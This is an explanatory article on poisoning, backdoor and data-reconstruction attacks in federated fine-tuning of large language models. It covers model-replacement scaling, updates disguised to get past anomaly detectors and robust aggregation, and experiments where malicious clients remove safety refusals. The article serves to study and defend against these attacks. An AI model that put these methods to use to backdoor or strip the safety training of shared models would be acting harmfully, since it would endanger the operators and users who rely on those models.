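# Security threats in the federated training of large language models

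## How federated fine-tuning works, and what poisoning meant before large models

Federated learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. Each party, called a client, may be a phone, a bank or a hospital. It trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends a server only the resulting changes to the model's numerical weights. The server combines the changes and sends out the updated model. Researchers at Google introduced the method in 2016 for mobile-phone tasks such as suggesting the next word on a keyboard, and more recent work applies it to large language models.

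Federated training is designed so that the server never sees a client's data. This also creates its main security problem, because the server cannot check what a client trained on or whether it trained honestly. A malicious client can send a change that damages the shared model or plants hidden behaviour in it, which researchers call poisoning. A curious server may also try to reconstruct a client's text from the change it received. In large language models, attackers can also target the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, which earlier models lacked. But most of the attacks and defences in use today come from work on much smaller models.

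### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, set out the standard procedure. Training runs in rounds. At the start of a round the server picks a set $S$ of clients at random and sends them the current weights $w_t$. Client $i$ runs ordinary gradient descent on its own $d_i$ examples, often for several passes, and arrives at new weights $w^i$. It returns the update $u_i = w^i - w_t$. The server averages the updates, giving clients with more data more say, and adds the result to the model:

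$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{i \in S} \frac{d_i}{d}\, u_i, \qquad d = \sum_{i \in S} d_i$$

This rule is called FedAvg. If every client took a single gradient step on all of its data, the formula would give exactly one step of gradient descent on the selected clients' combined data. Clients take many steps instead because communication is the main constraint, and McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds this way than with one step per round.

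The extra steps break the exact equivalence, and averaging two neural networks can produce a very bad one. McMahan and colleagues found that two networks trained on handwritten digits averaged badly when they started from different random weights. When both started from the same weights and trained on separate sets of 600 images, their average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg relies on this effect, since every round starts from shared weights.

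Clients usually hold different kinds of data. For example, a children's hospital and a heart clinic write different notes. Such data is called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). Because the data differs, honest clients' updates also differ, sometimes by a lot, so a server that looks for unusual updates will flag many honest ones.

### Fine-tuning a language model in rounds

Few clients could train a large language model from scratch. Most federated work on these models therefore concerns fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, as Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025) find in their survey, *Federated Large Language Models*. Fine-tuning starts from a base model, which has already been trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text.

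The commonest further step is instruction tuning, in which the model trains on pairs of an instruction $x$ and a response $y$. Training adjusts the weights to maximise

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

the log-probability of each token of the response given the instruction and the tokens before it. Safety training is training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. A base model that has been through it carries the refusals in its weights, where the clients' later training can alter them.

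Sending every weight in every round would be impractical for most clients, and Jiang and colleagues report that few projects do it. The usual alternative is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each chosen weight matrix $W_0$ of size $m \times n$ and add to it the product of two thin matrices, $B$ of size $m \times k$ and $A$ of size $k \times n$. For an input $x$ the layer now computes $W_0x + BAx$, up to a constant scale on the second term. Only $A$ and $B$ train, so the number of trainable weights for this matrix falls from $mn$ to

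$$k(m+n).$$

A square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16,777,216 weights, while its adapter at rank $k = 8$ has 65,536, or 1/256 as many. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives these sizes as typical examples. The reduction over a whole model can be larger, because LoRA does not have to adapt every matrix. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of matrix at rank 4 and cut the file that stores the result from 350 GB to 35 MB.

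Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so $BA$ is zero and the model at first behaves like the base model. In a federated run, the clients hold identical frozen weights, send their adapters to the server, and get back the combined adapter for the next round. Clients can therefore change the model, for better or worse, only through these small matrices. Averaging the $A$s and the $B$s separately does not give the average of the products $BA$, and this flaw has security consequences.

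### Poisoning a classifier

The older literature mostly dealt with classifiers, which are networks that assign an image or a record to one of a fixed list of classes. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) sorts attacks by what the attacker wants. An untargeted attack lowers accuracy on all inputs. A targeted attack makes the model misjudge only particular inputs. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains the attacker's trigger, such as a pattern of pixels or a natural feature of the scene.

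They also separate attackers by access. In data poisoning, the attacker can only tamper with the client's training data, and the client's software then correctly computes an update from the corrupted data. Label flipping is the simplest case. With an even number $C$ of classes numbered from 0, the attacker relabels class $y$ as $C-1-y$, so with ten digits, every 3 becomes a 6. Shejwalkar and colleagues also tried relabelling each example with the class a stand-in model rated least likely. Adding more flipped examples made the update longer and more damaging, but also easier for a defence to reject.

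In model poisoning, the attacker controls the client's software and can send the server any update. Shejwalkar and colleagues built a strong untargeted attack in which the client trains the model to increase its loss on clean data, then scales the resulting update to do as much harm as possible while still passing the server's checks.

An operator with a test set can see a large fall in accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a fall of a few points is harder to notice, because the operator does not know what accuracy an unattacked run would have reached. A backdoor is even harder to notice, since accuracy on ordinary inputs need not fall.

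### Model replacement

A malicious client can't easily plant a backdoor in a federated model just by training on backdoored examples. The server averages the client's update with many others, which dilutes the backdoor, and later rounds of honest training erase what is left. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, found an attack that overcomes both problems and needs only one malicious client in a single round.

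They write the server's rule without dataset weights. Let $N$ be the number of all clients in the federation and $\eta$ the server learning rate, which sets how far the model moves each round:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i \in S} u_i$$

If the server selects $q$ clients and sets $\eta = N/q$, this is a plain average. Now suppose the attacker has trained a model $X$ that does the ordinary task well and also contains the backdoor. It wants $w_{t+1} = X$. Putting $X$ on the left and solving for the attacker's own update $u_a$ gives

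$$u_a = \frac{N}{\eta}(X - w_t) - \sum_{\text{honest } i} u_i \;\approx\; \frac{N}{\eta}(X - w_t).$$

The approximation holds when the model has nearly converged, because by then the honest clients' updates reflect quirks in their own data and mostly cancel out. So the attacker multiplies the change it wants by the number of clients divided by the server learning rate.

If ten hospitals all take part in every round and $\eta = 1$, the scale factor is 10. Suppose one weight is 2.00 in the shared model and 2.50 in the attacker's model $X$, and the nine honest updates to it add up to 0.02. If the attacker sends its true change of 0.50, the weight moves by (0.50 + 0.02)/10 to 2.052, about a tenth of the way to 2.50. If it sends 5.00, the weight moves by (5.00 + 0.02)/10 to 2.502. Scaling is less exact early in training, when honest updates are larger. If each honest update were 0.30, the scaled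 attack would move the weight to 2.77 instead of 2.50. Under FedAvg with dataset weights, the factor becomes $d/d_a$, where $d_a$ is the attacker's own number of examples, so a hospital with 30% of the data needs to scale its update by only about 3.3.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) had already proved a more general result in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. Under any weighted average with non-zero weights, a single malicious client who knows the other updates can make the average equal any vector it chooses. Model replacement does not require knowing the other updates.

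Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked two models. The first was an image classifier with 2.7 million weights and 100 clients, which they taught to label cars with certain features as birds. The second was a very small language model, a next-word predictor with 10 million weights, trained on Reddit posts with about 83,000 users as clients. The backdoor made it finish a particular sentence with a word of the attacker's choice. In both models, one malicious client in one round raised the attack success rate (the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants) to almost 100% without reducing performance on the main task. Poisoned data without scaling failed in the same setting.

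An attacker who could return in later rounds could reach a 50% average success rate on the next-word model by controlling 0.01% of the clients, about eight people. Data poisoning needed far more clients, but the paper is inconsistent about the number, giving 400 in its introduction and 2.5% (about 2,000) in its results.

The backdoors faded as honest training continued. They lasted longer when the attack came late in training and when they were triggered by rare sentences rather than common ones. In the next-word model, 94% of the weights were word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words. A client changes only the embeddings of words in its own text, so few honest clients overwrite a backdoor that depends on rare words.

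An update ten or a hundred times too long is conspicuous, of course. The attacker can stop short of full replacement, which still worked well in the experiments, or build the disguise into training by minimising

$$\alpha L_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{anomaly}},$$

where the first term covers the main task and the backdoor, and the second measures how unusual the update looks to the server's detector. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of poisoning, describes later variants that limit the length and variance of the malicious update for the same reason. How often anyone could carry out model replacement for real is less clear. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) rates it as highly effective but less realistic in practice than a slow attack over many rounds, because the attacker must act near convergence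 and submit a heavily altered model.

### Rules that replace the average

If one client can steer any weighted average, the obvious remedy is to combine updates some other way, or at least to limit what a bad update can contribute. Rules that do either are commonly called robust aggregation.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses two aggregation rules that treat each weight separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the clients' values for each weight. The trimmed mean discards a fixed fraction of the largest values and the same fraction of the smallest, then averages the rest. In the ten-hospital example, nine values lie near zero and one is 5.00, so the median falls among the honest values. A trimmed mean that drops one value at each end removes the 5.00 and the lowest honest value, then averages the other eight.

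Blanchard and colleagues' rule, Krum, compares whole updates. The server receives $q$ updates and assumes that at most $f$ are malicious. It scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its $q-f-2$ nearest neighbours, then keeps the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. With ten hospitals and two possible attackers, each score covers the six nearest neighbours. Krum counts only near neighbours to prevent collusion. If the score covered all distances, one attacker could send a very distant update to shift the average of all the updates away from the honest ones, and a second could submit an update at that shifted average and be selected.

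A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the top-ranked updates. Practitioners often prefer it, although no one proved it robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues did so in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026).

All these rules need an honest majority. Krum's guarantee requires $2f + 2 < q$, which allows at most three attackers among ten hospitals. The rules also need the honest updates to lie close together, which is harder to satisfy. Yin and colleagues assume that every client draws its data from the same distribution. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the honest updates all come from the same distribution, and their proof also limits how widely these updates may scatter around the true gradient. For ten clients and two attackers, their formula requires the typical scatter to be less than one sixth of the gradient's length. Larger batches of data reduce the scatter that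 comes from chance, but not the scatter that comes from hospitals seeing different patients.

When honest updates vary widely, an attacker can hide a malicious one among them. One known attack takes the average honest update and shifts each weight by a small multiple of the normal spread, which is enough to do harm but too little to stand out. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum could even help their attacker. Late in training, updates that barely change the model tend to lie closest to the others, so Krum was likely to select a backdoored model that was close to the current one. Because Krum selects one update instead of averaging them, the attacker didn't need to scale it up.

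The rules can also reduce accuracy when nobody attacks. On an image task with 1,000 clients and non-IID data, Shejwalkar and colleagues recorded 86.6% accuracy for plain averaging and for the trimmed mean, 84.2% for the median, 86.2% for Multi-Krum and 46.9% for Krum. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the median lowered the small next-word model's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2%. The assumption that honest clients' updates are close together probably holds even less well for large language models, since clients may bring different tasks as well as different data.

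Rules that compare updates, such as Krum and the median, require the server to have access to each update. Secure aggregation in its standard form prevents this, because it uses cryptography to reveal only the sum of the updates to the server. Differential privacy uses clipping and noise to limit how much one record or one client can change the result. It is meant to protect data, but clipping also shrinks a scaled-up malicious update. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, settings strict enough to stop the backdoor also seriously reduced the model's ordinary accuracy.

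### How much of this matters in practice

Much of the research above assumes that many clients are malicious, commonly 20% to 50% in studies of untargeted poisoning. Shejwalkar and colleagues object that for a keyboard app with a billion installations, even 25% would mean controlling 250 million phones. They think an attacker might realistically compromise 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each device and keeping access to it. They add that anyone able to compromise a double-digit percentage of clients is probably an insider who could take over the server instead.

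At these shares, the untargeted attacks did little damage in large deployments. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images, plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy with no attack, 85.1% under data poisoning and 82.9% under model poisoning. With a robust rule, the loss was at most about one point, and capping the length of each update (norm bounding) protected the model about as well as more elaborate rules. Capping the number of examples each client could contribute was enough to limit the damage from data poisoning.

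The main reason is that the server samples only a small share of clients each round. If it draws 50 from a very large population in which one client in 10,000 is malicious, about one round in 200 includes an attacker.

I don't think this shows that plain averaging is safe. On a dataset of shopping records, model poisoning at the realistic share still lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 76.4%. The measure also favors the defender, because it uses the highest accuracy the model reached in any round and so excludes damage done after that peak. That is reasonable if the operator tests every round and keeps the best model, but otherwise it understates the harm.

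The finding is weakest for the kind of federation in which hospitals or banks would tune a language model together. Up to about a hundred organisations take part, and the server selects all of them every round, so sampling gives no protection. One compromised hospital in a group of ten is 10% of the clients, a thousand times the share assumed for model poisoning on phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested data poisoning in this setting, with the bad data coming from each organisation's customers or patients, and it had no effect. They did not test model poisoning by an organisation itself, which they considered impractical because contracts bind such clients and professionals maintain their software. These are fair reasons to think the attack unlikely, but they don't show how much damage a single compromised organisation could do.

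Their experiments also cover only attacks on overall accuracy, with no backdoors and no language models. They note that the results depend on the attacker's goal, because simple label flipping fails to ruin accuracy even on an undefended system, yet earlier work had used it to insert a backdoor past the best defences at the time.

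## Working out who can attack a federated run, and with what

Anyone assessing a federated run starts by listing everyone who could attack it. For each attacker, the assessor needs to know what it can change, what it can find out and what it wants. Most protections work against only some attackers. Robust aggregation, for instance, limits the influence of malicious clients but offers no protection if the server running it is malicious.

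### The attackers

| Attacker | Access | Knowledge | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious client | Its own data and training software, so it can send any update. It receives the shared model in each round it joins. | The current weights and training settings, but not other clients' data or updates. | Safety removal (making the shared model comply with harmful requests generally, without a trigger), a backdoor, or another client's text. |
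| Outsider who poisons an honest client's data | Only text that the client may collect, such as emails, reviews or web pages. | Perhaps the base model and the purpose of the run. | A backdoor, or a slant in the model's answers. |
| Curious server | Every update, unless secure aggregation hides them. It follows the agreed procedure. | The base model, the settings and every version of the shared model. | The clients' training text. |
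| Dishonest server | All of the above, plus the power to change the settings and the model it sends out. | The same as a curious server. | A backdoor, or altered weights that make updates reveal more text. |
| Supplier of the base model | The weights before the run starts, and nothing afterwards. | Every detail of the base model, but usually not who will fine-tune it or on what. | A backdoor that survives fine-tuning. |
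| User of the finished model | Prompts and responses, or the weights too if the owner releases them. | Perhaps the kind of records the clients hold. | Memorised text, harmful answers, or the use of a backdoor that someone else planted. |

A malicious client has the widest choice of goals. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) studies attackers who want to remove the model's safety behavior. Each controls one client and can train it on any data. Unsafe data is easy to get, because public datasets of unsafe responses exist and an ordinary language model can generate more. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) studies a malicious client that wants to steal a secret from an honest client's record and knows only the record's format. The attacker manipulates its own training, waits for the server to average the updates, and then queries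 the shared model to extract the secret.

An outsider has much less access. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* also covers an attacker who contributes a small set of training samples and never sees the training code, the loss function or the weights. In a federated run, this attacker must get text into an honest client's records, perhaps by writing to a hospital that trains on patient messages. Checking the hospital's software would not reveal the attack, because only the data is bad.

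Anyone with access to the server could try to learn clients' training data. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) lists the operator, a rogue employee, a hacker and a competing company among the candidates. It assumes that the attacker knows the base model completely, cannot collude with clients and knows nothing about their data in advance. A real attacker will often know more about the data, for example that the text in a medical project is medical.

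A server becomes dishonest when it changes something. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloud provider that colludes with a vendor to make a medical model recommend a particular clinic when a trigger phrase appears. The paper calls this server protocol-compliant because it sends out the model and averages the updates as agreed. But the server also fine-tunes the final model on poisoned text before releasing it, so for an assessment it counts as dishonest. It builds the poisoned text from client text it recovers from the updates. Secure aggregation would make that recovery harder but would not stop the server from altering the finished model.

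One party can also hold several roles. A company that supplies the base model and runs the server has the access that comes with both roles. Jiang, You and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Federated Learning Meets Large Language Models* that a run's architecture determines whom its participants must trust. A central server is a single point of failure. A run without one avoids that risk, but its clients need another way to validate each other's work.

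### What changes with a large language model

An attacker who targets a classifier works with a fixed list of answers, but a language model with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens can produce $V^T$ different responses of length $T$. Ye and colleagues note that label flipping does not transfer directly to instruction tuning, so their attacker pairs harmful instructions with fluent, compliant responses. The attack by Zhu and colleagues requires even finer control, because the model must answer the medical question properly and work the advertisement into the answer. Because nobody can list all the bad responses in advance, a tester has to decide which behaviour to look for and how to judge it, such as by matching known phrases or asking another model.

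The attacker may also need to teach a large language model less than they would a classifier. The language model has often picked up harmful abilities from its pre-training text, and safety training mostly teaches it to refuse to use them, so an attacker removing that safety training only has to undo the refusals. Ye and colleagues add that this removal resembles honest instruction tuning, since both train the model to answer directly and in detail. They attribute the failure of defences that compare updates to this similarity.

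Unlike federated classifiers, which usually start from random weights, a federated language model usually starts from a base model that anyone can download. An attacker can therefore simulate the whole federation on its own machines, using public datasets in place of the other clients' data, and adjust the attack until it works against the likely defences. The simulation is imperfect because the real clients' data may differ from the public data. Operators can run the same kind of test by attacking a copy of their own system before inviting clients to join.

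Clients that use LoRA train few weights. Ye and colleagues used adapters of rank 32, which give a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix 262,144 trainable weights, 1/64 of the number in the full matrix. Their attack still succeeded. LoRA also reduces the computing a malicious client needs, by as much as it does for an honest one.

Runs on large models also tend to be short. Ye and colleagues trained for 100 rounds, and the runs Carlson (2026) describes in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* took eight. By contrast, Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that small keyboard models trained for 3,000 rounds in one case and more than 8,600 in another. Backdoors in small models faded as honest training continued, and an eight-round run leaves little time for that. It also gives the attacker fewer chances to act, although a client that joins every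 round may not need many.

Text also changes a curious server's task. An image consists of continuous numbers, so a slightly wrong reconstruction still looks like the original, but text consists of discrete tokens. Jiang and colleagues argue in their 2025 survey that this makes gradient inversion, the reconstruction of training data from an update, more difficult. But a fixed vocabulary gives the attacker a finite list of candidates to check. In Zhu and colleagues' attack, the server checks which tokens fit the gradient of the model's first attention layer, then uses another language model to turn them into complete examples. The malicious clients in Ye and colleagues' attack run ordinary training on bad data, which is evidence against Jiang and colleagues' expectation that poisoning text requires more sophisticated strategies.

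Finally, a server can learn less from a test set about a language model than about a classifier, because no single score covers a language model's behaviour. In one of Ye and colleagues' experiments, the attacked model scored 4.14 on a common test of helpfulness, against 4.19 without the attack, while its safety scores fell sharply. Testing only helpfulness would have shown almost no change. Testing refusals as well would expose an attack that removes safety behaviour, but a backdoor could still go undetected unless the test happened to include its trigger.

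### Three malicious clients out of ten

Like the older research, studies of language models usually assume a large share of malicious clients, such as the 20% to 50% in *Safe-FedLLM* (2026). Ye and colleagues' main setup has ten clients, three of them malicious, and the server draws three clients at random in each round. On average 30% of the drawn clients are malicious, but in a single round it can be anything from none to all.

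There are $\binom{10}{3} = 120$ equally likely draws. The number of draws with exactly $j$ malicious clients is the number of ways to pick $j$ of the three malicious clients and $3-j$ of the seven honest ones:

$$\binom{3}{j}\binom{7}{3-j}$$

| Malicious clients in the round | Possible draws | Expected rounds in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 29.2 |
| 1 | 63 | 52.5 |
| 2 | 21 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 |

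At least one malicious client is present in 85 of the 120 draws (71%). Malicious clients are the majority in 22 draws, or about 18% of rounds. In those rounds the median gives no protection, because two malicious clients out of three can decide where the middle value falls.

Krum's guarantee requires at least five updates to tolerate even one attacker, and this server receives three. The scoring formula also breaks down, because with three updates and one assumed attacker it compares each update with $3-1-2=0$ neighbours. Drawing so few updates may therefore partly explain why Krum and the median failed in Ye and colleagues' experiments, but it is probably not the whole reason, since Krum also failed in their runs with 50 and 100 clients.

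An operator with only ten clients can reduce the risk of a malicious majority by drawing more of them per round. If three of the ten are malicious and the server draws five, the malicious clients form a majority in 21 of the 252 possible draws (8%). If it draws seven or more, they never do. Drawing more clients requires more computing and communication in each round.

If only one of the ten clients is malicious, a draw of three includes it in 36 of 120 cases (30%), and it never has a majority. Who the clients are determines whether to assume that one in ten, three in ten or one in ten thousand is malicious.

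### Three laboratories

Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, three US nuclear weapons laboratories, hold data that they cannot easily share. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) describes Chandler, their prototype of a jointly trained language model. The labs exchange only weights, under a memorandum of understanding that covers data management and weight transfer. According to Carlson, the project started with Meta's Llama 3 models, with up to 70 billion weights, and later added Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. The labs average copies of the whole model, not just adapters.

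One malicious lab would make up a third of this three-lab federation, a share within the range that *Safe-FedLLM* tests, and it would take part in every round. If all updates are weighted equally, it would need to multiply its update by only three to replace the shared model. Krum's guarantee does not cover one attacker among three clients. Protection against a malicious client therefore comes mainly from outside the training procedure. The labs know each other and have a written agreement, and an attacker would need an insider or a stolen account.

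The project has also used swarm learning, in which a randomly chosen client averages the updates, so a malicious lab would sometimes have the server's powers as well. For its larger models, the project uses FedAvg with a separate server, although Carlson gives memory use as the reason, not security.

How much outsiders matter depends on the data. They would struggle to get text into a lab's internal records. But the project's first test dataset consists of papers posted to the preprint server arXiv since January 2024, and anyone who can post a paper there could get text into a dataset like that. The suppliers of the base models are also potential attackers, since every run starts from their weights. The project has since added reinforcement learning, in which another language model judges the responses. If that model comes from outside, its supplier is a potential attacker too.

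Users of the finished model may be the most immediate concern. Staff at one lab could query a model trained on records from the other two, and the government programme behind the project aims to train on classified data. According to Sandia Lab News, keeping the model from memorising or reproducing the shared data needs further research.

### Millions of phones

In Google's keyboard app, Gboard, by contrast, the clients are phones whose owners Google cannot vet. Xu and Zhang (2025) report in *Synthetic and federated* that all of Gboard's production language models that learn from user data use federated learning with differential privacy.

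Daly and colleagues describe runs that use 6,500 phones per round. If one phone in 10,000 is malicious, a round contains 0.65 malicious phones on average, and the chance that it contains at least one is

$$1 - 0.9999^{6500} \approx 0.48.$$

So attackers would be present in about half the rounds, but each would contribute only 1/6,500 of an equally weighted average, and clipping would shrink any update an attacker scaled up. In a Gboard run that used data from 17.8 million phones, an attacker would have to control more than five million of them to reach the 30% that Ye and colleagues assume.

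How often the same phone can take part also matters. In Google's older system, phones that were available more often, or at unpopular times, were more likely to take part. An attacker could have exploited this by keeping its phones charged and online at odd hours. Across 5,000 rounds of training an English model, one phone could take part up to eight times. In a newer system, the limit was three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart.

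The newer system also changes what a malicious phone can send. Phones used to compute gradients and upload them. They now upload encrypted training data, and Google's servers compute the gradients inside trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that hide data from the machine's operator and can prove which program is running. Google still calls this federated learning because it defines the term by privacy principles, not by where the computation happens. Daly and colleagues present the design as a way to improve privacy and efficiency, but it should also help against model poisoning, since a malicious phone can still invent its data but can no longer submit an arbitrary update.

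A curious operator also sees less. Before uploading anything, a phone checks a public log for the programs that may process its data, and the operator sees only what those programs release. Clients must now trust the processors, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that the current generation of processors has known limitations. A dishonest operator can still alter a model after the protected program has released it.

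None of these federated keyboard models is large. Daly and colleagues have used the new system for models of up to 10 million weights, about the size of the next-word predictor that Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked in 2018. So for now, the older research on small models is a better guide to Gboard than experiments on models with billions of weights.

Gboard uses a large language model for proofreading, but Google tunes it on synthetic text because training such a model on phones would strain current federated systems. Xu and Zhang explain that small models trained on user data help decide how much weight each synthetic example receives. A malicious phone could therefore affect the large model only indirectly, by first influencing one of the small models.

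## Checking whether clients can remove the model's safety training

To make the shared model answer harmful requests, a malicious client trains on harmful instructions paired with helpful answers, using the same program and settings as everyone else, and uploads the result. In one experiment where three of the ten clients did this, the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely fell from 66% to 11%, while its helpfulness score stayed the same. How far safety falls depends mainly on the number of malicious clients, the base model and the honest clients' data.

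### Why ordinary training is enough

Instruction tuning raises the probability of each token in the example response. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so making one opening likelier makes the others less likely. Suppose the model opens its response to a harmful instruction with a refusal with probability $p$, and otherwise starts to answer. On a training example that answers, the loss for the opening is $-\ln(1-p)$. If $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the log-odds of refusing, the slope of that loss is

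$$\frac{d}{dz}\bigl[-\ln(1-p)\bigr] = p.$$

The gradient against refusal is therefore largest when the model is almost certain to refuse, and it shrinks as the model starts to comply. The rest of the answer takes less training, because the model has often learned the content in pre-training. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) likewise suggests that refusal is often a simple decision made in the first few tokens.

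Averaging does little to dilute a client's training on harmful instructions, because honest clients rarely train on such instructions and few of their updates counteract it. By contrast, a client that tries to plant a backdoor in a small model through training alone usually fails, because the honest updates outweigh its own.

Suppose nine honest hospitals hold 500 examples each, and 3% of these, or 15 per hospital, pair a harmful instruction with a refusal. (Al Mamun and colleagues use this mix in their federated runs.) Together the nine hold 135 refusals, so a single malicious client with 500 harmful answers outnumbers them. If the model learned one refusal rate for all harmful instructions and matched it to the pooled data, it would refuse 135 times out of 635, or 21% of the time. With $h$ honest clients, $m$ malicious ones, datasets of equal size and a fraction $s$ of refusals in the honest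 data, the rate is

$$r = \frac{hs}{hs+m}.$$

This formula is only a rough guide. FedAvg only approximates training on pooled data, a short run may stop well before it reaches this rate, and the formula leaves out the refusals that a base model with safety training starts with. But it shows why the attacker doesn't need the scaling that model replacement requires. The attacker competes only with the honest clients' few examples about harmful requests, however much other data those clients hold. The attacker also doesn't need a trigger, because it wants the model to comply with every harmful request.

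Flipped labels are easier to detect than harmful answers. If a client trains a classifier to label cats as dogs, its updates conflict with those of every honest client that has pictures of cats. Training on harmful answers should produce updates that are harder to distinguish from honest ones, if it resembles honest instruction tuning as Ye and colleagues argue. To check this, they gave ten clients five datasets, two of them harmful, and compared the directions of the updates in round 100. The malicious updates formed no visible cluster.

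*Safe-FedLLM* reports that honest and malicious updates differ, and it uses a classifier that learns the difference beforehand from labelled examples of both. So the updates are probably distinguishable, but a server that only compares them with one another may miss the difference.

### Ye and colleagues' experiment

Ye and colleagues started with the pre-trained version of Llama2-7B, not the chat version, which Meta had already trained to refuse. The refusals in this experiment must therefore have come largely from the honest clients' data, and the attack worked mostly by keeping the model from learning to refuse.

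Each of the ten clients, three of them malicious, held 500 examples. In each of the 100 rounds, the server drew three clients, and each ran ten training steps with 16 examples per step. The honest clients held data from LMSYS-Chat or WildChat, two public collections of chatbot conversations. The malicious clients held either unsafe responses from BeaverTails, a public dataset with human safety labels, or harmful pairs that Ye and colleagues generated with Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model. All training ran on a single consumer graphics card.

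To measure safety, they gave the finished model harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard test set. One score counts responses that contain typical refusal phrases. Another comes from MD-Judge, a language model that classifies each response as safe or unsafe. They measured helpfulness by the first-turn score on MT-Bench, a common test of general ability. Each table cell below gives the result without the attack, then with it.

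| Honest data | Malicious data | Refusal phrases (%) | Safe by MD-Judge (%) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 82.88 → 49.81 | 66.15 → 25.96 | 4.19 → 4.14 |
| LMSYS-Chat | Generated | 82.88 → 43.27 | 66.15 → 11.35 | 4.19 → 4.19 |
| WildChat | BeaverTails | 79.04 → 38.65 | 43.27 → 12.31 | 4.75 → 4.54 |
| WildChat | Generated | 79.04 → 30.58 | 43.27 → 5.78 | 4.75 → 4.40 |

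The generated data did more damage than the human-labelled data in both cases, so an attacker can automate the work without weakening the attack. Two other models produced attack data that worked nearly as well as Mistral's.

The two safety scores differ widely. After the attack with generated data on LMSYS-Chat, phrase matching classified 43% of responses as safe, while MD-Judge classified 11% as safe. Phrase matching alone is a poor test because a response can contain an apology and still give the harmful answer. A federated model can also be unsafe without any attacker. In the WildChat run with only honest clients, MD-Judge classified more than half of the responses as unsafe.

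These figures come from the tables, which are the same in the 2024 version and the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025. The text differs from the tables in places. For LMSYS-Chat with generated data, the text gives the fall in the MD-Judge score as 52.50 points, but the table gives 54.80. The abstract mentions a 70% reduction in safety. The MD-Judge score never falls by 70 points, but the falls range from 61% to 87% of the score without the attack.

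The attack also worked in larger federations. With 30% of clients malicious, the MD-Judge score fell from 55.96 to 11.35 among 50 clients and from 54.62 to 9.42 among 100. Helpfulness dropped by about 0.3 in both, so the attack is sometimes detectable on that measure. When half of each honest client's data was programming examples, the MD-Judge score fell from 42.12 to 7.50, and the model's success rate on a coding test fell from 17.07% to 14.63%. Robust aggregation gave little protection in any of these settings.

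### Starting from models that already refuse

Many operators will start from a model that its developer has trained to refuse harmful requests. *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2024) tested four such models: Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All 15 clients took part in every round. Depending on the experiment, none, one or five of them were malicious and trained on unsafe responses from BeaverTails. The others trained on medical exam questions or mathematics problems.

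Li and colleagues also varied which weights the clients could train. The first method was LoRA. The second, (IA)³, learns numbers that scale some of the signals inside the model. The third trains only the scale factors in the normalisation layers. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, these methods train 0.59%, 0.009% and 0.004% of the weights respectively, and they train less than 1% for every model.

An OpenAI model judged whether each response was harmful. Before training, the attack success rate was under 4% for all four models. By round 20, it exceeded 70% in most LoRA runs and was typically between 40% and 60% with (IA)³ and the normalisation method, which train fewer weights. It also rose substantially in runs with one malicious client among fifteen. Training fewer weights therefore reduced the damage but did not prevent it. It also made honest training less reliable, as LoRA always raised medical accuracy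 but the other two methods sometimes lowered it.

These attacks may have worked quickly partly because each client ran 50 training steps per round at a learning rate of 0.001. Ye and colleagues used ten steps and a rate that started at 0.00005, so their clients changed the model much less in each round.

An operator who tests a model only on its intended task might not notice that malicious clients have weakened its safety training. Twelve honest clients and three malicious ones trained Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct with LoRA for 20 rounds, and the server combined their updates by plain averaging. When the honest clients held medical questions, attack success on AdvBench rose from 1.3% to 83.5%, while medical accuracy improved from 56.9% to 64.5%.

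When the honest clients trained on mathematics problems, attack success reached 49.5% and mathematics accuracy rose from 80.0% to 83.5%. When half the honest clients trained on each subject, attack success was 77.5%. Li and colleagues do not explain why mathematics data left the model safer, but the difference means that a result from one domain may not apply to another.

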